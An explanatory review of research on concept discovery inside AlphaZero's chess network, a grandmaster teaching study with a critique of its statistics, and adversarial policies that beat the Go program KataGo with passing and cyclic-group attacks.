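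AlphaZero has 16,384 activations at layer 19 for each position, while the lines from one position supply at most a few dozen comparisons. With so many more unknowns than conditions, a suitable vector will nearly always exist, and one would usually exist even if the preferred line were chosen at random. Finding a vector is therefore no evidence of a concept, so the method depends on whether the vector also fits other positions. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position.

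The researchers checked whether the method could recover concepts that people had already labelled, fitting vectors to some positions and testing the inequalities on others. At layer 19, the inequalities held in 99% of tests for the presence of a piece, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. For the pieces, fitting to ten examples often worked nearly as well as using the full set.

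The researchers searched 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for more examples of a new concept. They counted a position as a prototype if the preferred line scored at least as high on the concept's vector as the rejected line at every step. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are close to Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep an advantage. The researchers describe this concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify.

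Even a meaningless vector would have some prototypes by chance. If it had a 50% chance of ordering each pair correctly and the five steps were independent, it would fit one position in 32, or about 940 of the 30,000. The true number would probably be higher, because successive positions in a line resemble each other. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove such vectors.

### The teachability filter

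The first filter tests whether a weaker network can learn the concept from examples. The researchers used an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero (a copy saved during training) as the student. They picked the latest one that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measured how often the two chose the same move on the rest.

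Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so a second student learned from the same teacher using other positions from AlphaZero's games. According to the appendix of the 2023 version, the researchers selected these positions using a random vector in place of a concept vector. This is a good control because it follows the same procedure without the concept.

In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, students trained on a concept's prototypes did better on unseen prototypes than students trained on the random set. After 50 passes through a small number of examples, the prototype-trained students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

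But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so part of their advantage was general. Prototypes may be better training examples than average positions. According to the 2023 version, these students improved more on unseen prototypes of their own concept than on random positions, and only that difference suggests they learned something specific to the concept.

A further experiment supports the view that prototypes teach something specific to their concept. The researchers linked concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, trained students on one concept and tested them on others. The students improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, even after allowing for some concepts being easier to learn. This difference would be hard to explain if all prototypes taught the same general lesson.

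The published learning curves come from a student with only 16,000 training iterations. McGrath and colleagues had former world champion Vladimir Kramnik assess games played by AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. He found that this version had a crude understanding of material, and it lost all 100 games against the version with 32,000 steps. If the two training runs are comparable, the student lacked a lot of ordinary chess knowledge as well as advanced concepts. Its progress therefore shows that the prototypes are instructive, but it doesn't show that they teach anything a strong player doesn't already know.

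Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts were removed at this stage. They attribute this figure to the rule for choosing the student, which requires agreement below 20%, so it shouldn't be read as the share of concepts that a student tried and failed to learn.

The number of vectors also overstates the number of distinct ideas. Before mapping how the concepts relate to one another, the researchers dropped 580 of 1,371, including some human-labelled ones, because they were almost perfectly correlated with others.

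### The novelty filter

The second filter asks whether a concept belongs more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network. For each set, they calculated the main directions in which the activations vary, and then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first k of these directions. The novelty score is

(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games).

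If the first 100 directions from human games rebuild a concept's vector with an error of 0.40, and the first 100 from AlphaZero's games rebuild it with an error of 0.35, the concept's score is the difference, 0.05. A concept passes if its score is positive for every number of directions, k, that the researchers tried.

The second filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first, leaving about 1.7% of the original vectors. It is much less demanding than the first. A concept passes even if human games represent it almost perfectly, as long as AlphaZero's games represent it slightly better at every k. The test also favors these vectors because the method derived them from AlphaZero's games. Running the whole procedure on human games would show how many vectors pass for that reason alone.

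### Do the ranks show knowledge that humans lack?

Schut and colleagues also compared the two sets of positions as a whole. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. They treat rank informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

| Rank of activations | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
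| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last before the network splits into its value and policy outputs. Layers 20 and 21 belong to the value output, and layer 23 to the policy output. The researchers used the comparison to choose layers 19 and 23 for their search for new concepts. They also cite it as evidence that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge.

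At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than human games, a difference of about 5%, so at least 412 independent directions in AlphaZero's sample do not occur in the human one. The two ranks aren't enough to determine how many directions occur only in the human sample. Calculating the rank of the combined samples would give the number of directions unique to each.

The result may also depend on the sample. Schut and colleagues used more positions than there are activations in any layer, so the number of positions does not limit the maximum rank. But both ranks at layer 19 are only about half that maximum, and more positions might raise either of them. Grandmasters have played far more than 17,184 positions, and a direction missing from this sample may appear in other human games. Repeating the calculation on several samples would show whether a difference of 412 is large.

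AlphaZero's positions might simply be more varied than the human ones. The researchers reply that the human games have a slightly higher rank at the input. However, both input ranks are close to the maximum of 736, the number of piece placements a single board allows (twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares, minus the 32 cases that would put a pawn on the first or last row). When both ranks are this close to the maximum, they are a poor measure of which set has more unusual combinations of pieces, and the later layers respond to combinations.

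A more basic problem with inferring knowledge from the ranks is that both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures how that network responds to two collections of positions, not what grandmasters know. A grandmaster may understand a position without ever having reached one like it. Games between players who move at random would also produce positions that grandmasters never reach, and a higher rank for those games wouldn't be evidence of chess knowledge. The ranks support the claim that AlphaZero's games lead its network into some states that this sample of human games does not, but they don't show that those states contain chess knowledge or that people lack it.

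### Amplifying a concept

A concept vector could pass both filters even if AlphaZero never used it to choose a move. The 2023 version includes an intervention that addresses this. The researchers took the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles sorted by theme, with 100 positions for each. They found a vector for each theme, such as placing a knight on a secure advanced square, and then shifted the activations towards it:

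z′ = (1 − α) z + α β (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v.

Here z is the original list of activations, α controls the overall size of the change, and β sets the strength of the added concept. The researchers checked how often the policy output's top move was an accepted solution to the puzzle. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's choices on puzzles with that theme. The improvement was largest for the vectors that did best in the earlier tests on labelled positions. This suggests that the better vectors capture something that affects the choice of move.

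With the researchers' chosen values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.01, though, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector only 1% as long as what remains. Some of the effect could therefore come from shrinking the activations. The difference between good and poor vectors is evidence against this, since the shrinkage is the same for both, but the vectors belong to different themes with different puzzles. Larger values of β did not help in the tuning runs, which used two of the themes. At layer 23, the score was 59.4% with β = 0.01, 58.6% with 0.1 and 40.3% with 2.

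A random vector of the same length would be a more direct control. Jiao and colleagues used a random control when they steered Maia-2, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. Amplifying features connected with the relevant concept raised Maia-2's accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

Schut and colleagues report amplification only for the human-labelled themes, not for the newly discovered concepts. The new concepts would be harder to test because no independent collection of puzzles exists for them. The researchers could have set some prototypes aside in advance, amplified a new vector in the weaker version of AlphaZero on those positions, and checked whether that version switched to the final version's move. Without such a test, the evidence that the new vectors influence AlphaZero's play is indirect and comes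 from the same method's success on known concepts.

### Concepts in unfamiliar positions

The prototypes used to train and test the students all came from AlphaZero's games. A vector might work on them because it matches arrangements of pieces that are common in those games, and fail when the same idea appears in a different setting. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this for human concepts in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), using Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting squares. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays without search, rather than AlphaZero.

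Expert players labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, including open files and control of the centre. The researchers adapted the method of Schut and colleagues to find a vector for each concept. Averaged over the six concepts, vectors fitted to standard chess were right in 82.1% of tests on standard positions and 73.9% of tests on Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points for control of the centre and by 11.2 points for secure knight squares. According to the abstract, the drop was 10–20% for all the methods they tried, but in the paper's table no concept falls by more than 11.7 points with any method.

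Accuracy on Chess960 stayed well above 50%, so much of what the vectors captured carried over. This supports a weaker conclusion than Lomasov and colleagues' claim that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Vectors fitted only to Chess960 positions did no better there, averaging 72.0%, which may be due to the small number of examples as much as to the network. Lomasov and colleagues also only read concepts from the activations, and didn't test whether those concepts affect the network's moves.

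They also found that accuracy fell with depth, from roughly 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They interpret this as the network's thinking becoming "alien", but later layers could also store the same information in a form that a simple probe can't read. Either way, because the search for concepts in AlphaZero concentrated on late layers, a vector found there may be hard to match with a human concept even if the idea is familiar.

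### Later searches for concepts

More recent studies look for many concepts at once instead of solving a separate problem for each. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) builds on the idea of concepts that unfold over a line of play. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, without anyone labelling the features in advance.

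Lin and colleagues used related methods on Leela's BT4 network and checked some of the resulting features against written chess rules. One feature marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. When the feature was active, the rule held 97.0% of the time, and the feature was active in 86.6% of the cases covered by the rule. The corresponding figures were lower, at 67.0% and 10.0%, for a feature that marks squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate mate. Monroe and colleagues trained a similar tool on Maia-3, another network that predicts human moves, and report that many of its features match tactics such as forks and pins.

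These checks make the labels more reliable than descriptions based on a few examples. They also favour familiar ideas, because a researcher can write a rule only for a concept that is already defined. A feature that matched no rule might represent a new concept, a mixture of old ones or nothing useful, and these studies have no test like the teachability filter to tell which.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for concepts by asking a language model to propose motifs, without examining a network's internals. Each motif is a short computer program, such as one that checks whether a player has more material. They keep a motif if it is true more often in winning positions than in losing ones and does not largely repeat an earlier motif. Eight models produced 192 motifs. To explain a particular move, the method selects the motifs that best distinguish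 the positions that move leads to from those after a weaker move.

The researchers scored these explanations on unseen positions, including some that closely resemble the good ones but lack the advantage. The best average score was 29.6%, from Claude Fable 5, compared with 3.1% when the same model proposed motifs directly. Fifteen titled players preferred the new explanations in 59.9% of 232 choices, although 50% is within the margin of error. Many of the motifs are familiar, with material advantage and the bishop pair among the most common. Anyone can run Press and Golubev's programs on a new position to see where the programs fail, though the researchers do not claim to reproduce the engine's reasoning.

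The concepts from AlphaZero are much harder for outsiders to check. A concept vector has meaning only within the network it came from, and Schut and colleagues state in their 2025 paper that AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. They did publish the prototypes (example positions) they showed to four grandmasters, who chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying them.

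## Did grandmasters learn the concepts?

Four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions, and in 24 of 51 new puzzles (47%) afterwards. The improvement is probably more than luck. But nobody in the study practised on positions unconnected with the concepts, so the grandmasters may have learned the concepts or just become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves.

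### The study

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the Lichess blog. Schut and colleagues describe them as current or former world champions in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. The published results don't show which player got which score.

The study had three phases:

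1. Each grandmaster received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and chose a move in every puzzle.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles again, this time with the lines of play that AlphaZero's tree search preferred.
3. The grandmaster solved four new puzzles for each of the same concepts.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The players also wrote down their thoughts in every phase. The paper reports that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but this counts the first set twice, so each saw about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

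The four players studied 13 concepts between them, and no two players studied the same one. Schut and colleagues chose this design because they could not predict which concepts people could learn and because the players had little time. As a result, a change in the score for one concept could be due to the concept, the player or the particular puzzles.

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's analysis of them, much as they would when using any strong engine to prepare for a game. They never saw a concept vector, or a name or description for any concept. The work on AlphaZero's internals determined only which positions they studied. To show that this work helped, the study would have to establish that the grandmasters learned more from these positions than they would have from other positions in AlphaZero's games.

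### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, where Black can attack the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and White has the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

Whether Black's pawn is on h6 or h7 can matter a few moves later. In one line, White's queen captures a pawn in the centre, and Black moves a knight to g4, which exposes the queen to attack from a bishop. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up nine points for six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but White would be losing if the pawn were on h7.

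Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already know the idea of provoking a pawn weakness. They suggest the queen sacrifice may be the new element, because White gets no immediate return for it and goes on developing pieces. But the sacrifice appears only in a side line. In the line AlphaZero rates best for both sides, the pawn still goes to h6, but White keeps the queen and ends up slightly better.

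There is also a simpler reason for the bishop move, which the grandmaster recognised after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can get a good position by moving a knight to h5 and then advancing a pawn to f5. This plan works less well when Black has a pawn on h6, which also gives White a target for an attack. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. AlphaZero moves White's queen to d2, which stops a black knight from reaching e4 and prepares to advance the pawn on the b-file. That advance is unusual because White's king is on b1, behind the pawn. The grandmaster preferred to push a pawn on the other side of the board.

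This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third. In one of the solved puzzles, White moves a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6 to discourage White from advancing a pawn to f4.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a mixture of improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. They acknowledge that what the puzzles have in common may not be clear. Their description would fit many good chess moves, and neither of the solved puzzles depends on a queen sacrifice, the most unusual idea in the first puzzle. Solving them is therefore weak evidence that the grandmaster had learned that idea.

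The researchers also tried to explain the concept through its links to human ones. It is linked to space (control of territory) and to recapturing material. But the full network, described in Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), contains 29% of all possible links. A typical concept is linked to more than 200 others, so a link to a familiar one doesn't narrow down a concept's meaning very much.

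### Concepts the grandmasters did not learn

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The grandmaster who tried four concepts solved only one more puzzle in the third phase than in the first.

Schut suggests some of the failures came from "overthinking". In the third phase, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as a miss. She suspects they had learned the concept but still trusted more familiar strategies.

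If so, the scores understate what the players learned. But strong players consider several moves in most positions, and might have mentioned AlphaZero's move just as often before they studied its solutions. Counting the mentions in both phases would help to settle this, but other researchers can't do so because Schut and colleagues have withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

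### How strong are the numbers?

| | First player | Second player | Third player | Fourth player | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved before study | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 16 | 13 of 52 |
| Solved after study | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 24 of 51 |
| Change in percentage points | +42 | +25 | +17 | +9 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's improvement as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. The difference hardly affects the total.

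If all 103 answers were independent, the overall rise would be about 2.3 times its standard error, and luck would produce a change that large, up or down, about one time in 50. The answers are not independent, because a player who is tired or unusually cautious in one phase may miss several puzzles for the same reason, and puzzles chosen for the same concept may be hard in the same way.

The total also depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who accounts for five of the 11 additional solutions. Without that player, the score rises from 13/40 to 19/39, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors even if the answers are treated as independent.

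The results for individual concepts are also suggestive. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two. If they had learned nothing and had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle in either phase, the average for the whole study, they would have improved on four or five concepts by luck and got worse on about as many, given four puzzles in each phase. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to go either way, eight or more would have been improvements about 5% of the time.

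Schut and colleagues report much stronger evidence. They found an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The average is right, since 11 additional solutions divided by 13 concepts is 0.85, but the standard error looks too small for the published counts.

The standard error depends on how much the gains differ between concepts. Each gain is a whole number of puzzles, eight are positive, three are zero, two are negative, and they add up to 11. The most even set of gains that fits these facts has five gains of 2, three of 1, three of 0 and two of −1. The sum of their squares is 25, so

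standard deviation = √[(25 − 11²/13) / 12] = 1.14

standard error = 1.14 / √13 = 0.32.

Dividing by 13 instead of 12, a slightly different convention, gives 0.30. Any other set of gains that fits the counts gives a larger value. By this calculation, 0.12 can't be the ordinary standard error of the average gain over the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues may have calculated it another way, or it may be a mistake. Schut's thesis repeats the figure.

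The correction makes the evidence much weaker. With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and the usual threshold for significance with 13 concepts is about 2.2. The gains could also be spread less evenly across concepts and still match the counts, which could put the result below the threshold.

Schut and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper, where they say that a larger study is needed to draw statistical conclusions and that theirs "should only be seen as a proof of concept". This caveat describes the evidence better than the reported standard error does.

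### Did the concepts cause the improvement?

Even a real improvement might not show that the grandmasters learned the concepts. By the third phase, each had seen AlphaZero's solutions to at least twelve puzzles and had usually missed most of them. A sensible player would conclude that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles and start looking for stranger ones. That could raise the score on the new puzzles without any understanding of the concepts behind them.

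When the researchers taught the concepts to weaker versions of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training others on positions sampled at random from AlphaZero's games. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

Schut and her coauthors acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They argue that top players search for such moves routinely and so should be harder to prime than weaker players. Schut adds in her thesis that these players already work extensively with engines, and that learning to look for the patterns an engine would consider would be useful anyway.

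The reply about routine is reasonable, but the results weaken it. One of the four grandmasters did not choose AlphaZero's move in any of the first twelve puzzles, so habits formed by working with engines were clearly not enough for that player. Looking for unusual moves in general is also different from knowing that these puzzles reward them.

Schut is right that general learning would be useful, but it would not show that the grandmasters learned the concepts. If any selection of AlphaZero's analysis would have helped them just as much, there was no need to search its activations for concepts, and grandmasters have already been studying engine analysis for decades.

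The researchers could have tested this with puzzles they already had. Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so half of the puzzles in the third phase could have come from concepts that another player had studied. If players improved equally on both halves, the learning would be general. If they improved more on the concepts they had studied themselves, they would have learned something from how the puzzles were grouped.

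Such a test would need more players, though. With about 50 answers of each kind, the difference between the two halves would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a 20-point effect would be hard to distinguish from luck. With 400 answers of each kind, the standard error would be about 3.5 points. Schut and colleagues studied only top grandmasters because they thought that learning something beyond human knowledge would take experts at its frontier, and this restriction makes a study of that size difficult.

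### What counted as correct

A grandmaster's answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is usually a good standard. But a position may have several good moves, and a move nearly as good as AlphaZero's scored the same as a blunder.

Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero and people play with different aims. AlphaZero is trained to play the best move against a perfect opponent, while a person may choose a move that sets problems for an opponent who is short of time or energy. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, a player might score higher just by adopting its aim, without learning a new concept.

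A better measure would be how much each move reduced the player's winning chances, according to a strong engine other than AlphaZero. This would give partial credit for good alternatives and show whether the grandmasters chose better moves or only moves more like AlphaZero's.

### Missing concepts or missed calculations?

The Lichess post raises a different objection, about the puzzles the grandmasters missed at the start. It argues that players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they overlook a critical move later in the line. They may also misjudge which of several ideas matters most. The initial misses might then show only that AlphaZero calculates better, not that it has concepts people lack.

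The bishop puzzle supports this objection. The queen sacrifice works with a pawn on h6 but fails with the pawn on h7. A player can't distinguish the two cases using a general principle about sacrifices, and has to calculate the line. Schut's own analysis of the puzzle with the unusual pawn advance also supports the objection, because it favors "concrete analysis" over general rules.

Poor calculation can't easily explain why the grandmasters' scores went up, because nobody's calculation improves much after twelve puzzles. It could explain why every player's later score stayed below 60%. That possibility therefore weakens the case that AlphaZero has knowledge beyond human understanding more than it weakens the case that the grandmasters learned something.

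Researchers could distinguish poor calculation from a missing concept by showing players the critical line and asking which side it favours. A player who understands the concept but calculates badly should do well once shown the moves, while one who lacks the concept might still misjudge the final position. In the bishop puzzle, for example, a player might see the whole queen sacrifice and wrongly conclude that White has lost too much material.

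### Later evidence

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the study with other players. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why it rejected those moves. The second suggestion addresses a weakness of the teaching phase, which showed players AlphaZero's answers but not what was wrong with their own.

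Press and Golubev scored explanations of chess moves by how well their motifs apply to new positions, not by whether players chose better moves after reading them, so their study doesn't replace a teaching experiment.

In Go, there is evidence of learning on a much larger scale. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved after superhuman programs introduced unconventional strategies. Those players learned from the programs' moves, without anyone extracting concepts from the networks. Because people can already learn a good deal this way, a teaching experiment in chess would need to compare instruction in AlphaZero's concepts with ordinary study of its games.

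## How was KataGo beaten without looking inside it?

People can find a program's weaknesses from its moves alone. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to play against KataGo and rewarded it only for winning. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human. The researchers started with no theory of where KataGo was weak and learned of the weakness from the games their program won.

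### The rules that matter

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on a point of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that can't make two eyes or connect to a safe group is dead. Dead stones often stay on the board, since both players can see that they can't be saved and capturing them would waste moves.

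A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. In these matches, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point surrounded only by their stones.

### Training the opponent

An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its mistakes. The adversary that beat KataGo learned by playing a frozen copy of it, whereas KataGo had learned by playing itself. The adversary trained only on its own turns in those games, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

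The adversary also needed a different tree search. An ordinary search uses the program's own network to predict both sides' moves, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's moves from the policy output of KataGo's network, and chose the adversary's moves in much the usual way.

Suppose the adversary threatens a large group, and KataGo's policy gives only a 2% probability to the one move that would save the group. A search that assumed good replies would rate the threat as pointless. The adversary's search mostly explores lines in which KataGo plays elsewhere, so it rates the threat highly.

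This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The simpler method was accurate enough for most of their experiments.

The adversary's network started from random weights, so it would have lost every game against a strong opponent and learned little about winning. The researchers therefore trained it first against early published versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold. In the more successful of their two attacks, it faced eleven KataGo networks playing without search. They then had the last of these networks play with search, which they increased in steps from 2 visits to 131,072.

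That attack took about 2,223 days of computing on one V100, a type of graphics processor, or 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's own training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%. The adversary played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and its network needs about a fiftieth as much computation as KataGo's to evaluate a position.

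### What access the attack needed

The adversary needed KataGo's move probabilities for any position the adversary's search reached, and a copy of KataGo to play as many games as training required. The researchers used KataGo's older networks early in training and built the adversary with KataGo's training software. They did not use the weights or activations of the network they attacked.

This is still a lot of access, although anyone who downloads KataGo has it. Someone who could only play KataGo over the internet could not have trained the adversary this way, because the adversary's search depends on knowing how likely KataGo is to make each reply.

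### The passing attack

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained beat a version of KataGo that played without search in 99.9% of games, after only 20 days of computing on one V100 GPU. It secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was much stronger. A person would regard the scattered stones as dead and KataGo as far ahead. But under the rules of these matches, an area with stones of both colours around its empty points counts for neither player, so KataGo had to capture the scattered stones to score there. KataGo passed instead, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

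KataGo's outputs were badly wrong in these positions. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that this result depends on an unusual way of scoring. People normally remove the stones they agree are dead before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the scoring rules used in the test more than under any others, and that they had set it to play by those rules. They had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass its turn as a person would. KataGo therefore made a mistake under the rules it was given, but few Go players would count the result as a defeat.

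This weakness was also easy to fix. The adversary could not win once KataGo used a small amount of search, 32 visits per move. The researchers then added a rule that let KataGo pass only when its remaining moves all lay inside territory it could not lose. With this rule, KataGo without search won all 1,600 test games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions passing is the best move. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat KataGo with the rule but lost to the original version.

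### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version, and this time the adversary found the cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A player can usually save a surrounded ring by capturing the stones inside it or breaking through the stones around it, but KataGo often does neither until it is too late.

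A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary began with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. On move 20, the adversary started to build a small group in one quarter of the board. Any good player would consider this group dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre.

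KataGo surrounded the small group with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary took more than a hundred moves to enclose the ring. KataGo often played elsewhere during this time, although it had simple ways to save the ring. The expert thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found them.

On move 189, the adversary closed the ring's last way out. KataGo could no longer save the ring and had lost the game, although play continued for another 109 moves. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

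The adversary learned to make rings during training, without being designed to. Partway through training, it beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by surrounding large groups that were about to run out of liberties, and most of those groups were not rings. It turned to rings later, and it consistently beat KataGo when KataGo used a lot of search only near the end of training.

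### More search helps, but not enough

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in its test games. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last result comes from only 50 games, so the true win rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be surprisingly high for an opponent that searches so little.

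Search corrected nearly all of Leela's forgotten puzzles. In the cyclic attack, however, KataGo's evaluation often stays wrong until just before the capture, so a search must look almost that far ahead to find the danger.

The researchers tested whether more search would help KataGo, using ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. They returned to its last chance to win in each game and gave it 500,000 visits, and it preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. However, those games were against an earlier version of the adversary. The finished version set deeper traps. In games where KataGo had 10 million visits, its last chance came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing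 move in all five.

The adversary's mistakes also help KataGo survive. In each of ten games it lost, the adversary had created a ring or something close to one. In four of them it missed a chance to capture the ring, sometimes because its search had wrongly assumed that KataGo would not defend.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary is a poor Go player in general. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The researchers also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It may have been at some disadvantage because its search still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

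The adversary beats KataGo but loses to beginners, so it must be exploiting a specific fault in KataGo. If it had also beaten strong human players, its wins might only have meant that Wang and colleagues had found a way to train a good Go program with less computation.

The same fault exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess program Leela) and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched enough to beat top professionals. These win rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win none of the games. The adversary's search also still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponents'.

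People can transfer the method more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

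His method has the same stages as the adversary's. He places a group for the program to surround, encloses the resulting ring, and secures the capture before the program defends. He also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He could do this because the attack is a general plan that works in many positions without relying on an exact sequence of moves.

Other players have since done the same. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among other programs that cyclic attacks can beat. KataGo's creator, David Wu, confirmed both the passing and the cyclic weaknesses himself.

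Few results about neural networks are this easy to check, because anyone with a copy of KataGo can replay the games or try the attack. The games also let us predict that KataGo will probably misjudge a surrounded ring. But they don't explain why its network misjudges rings, so they don't show which other shapes it would misjudge or what change to its training would fix the problem. A training run that found no attack wouldn't show that KataGo was safe, since a longer run might find one.

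### Searching for bad positions instead

In the same year, Lan and colleagues found errors in KataGo and three similar programs by searching over positions instead of training an opponent. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that already belonged to one player. They looked for cases where the extra stones led the program to make a losing move.

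The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits to decide automatically which stones were meaningless and which moves were bad. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed this stronger player's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. In the easier version of the test, a move counted as a serious error if it lowered the chances by at least 50 percentage points. Each game offered about 600,000 altered positions to search. The researchers made the search more than a hundred times faster, partly by first checking the tested program's output, which took little compute, and running the stronger player only when that output looked wrong.

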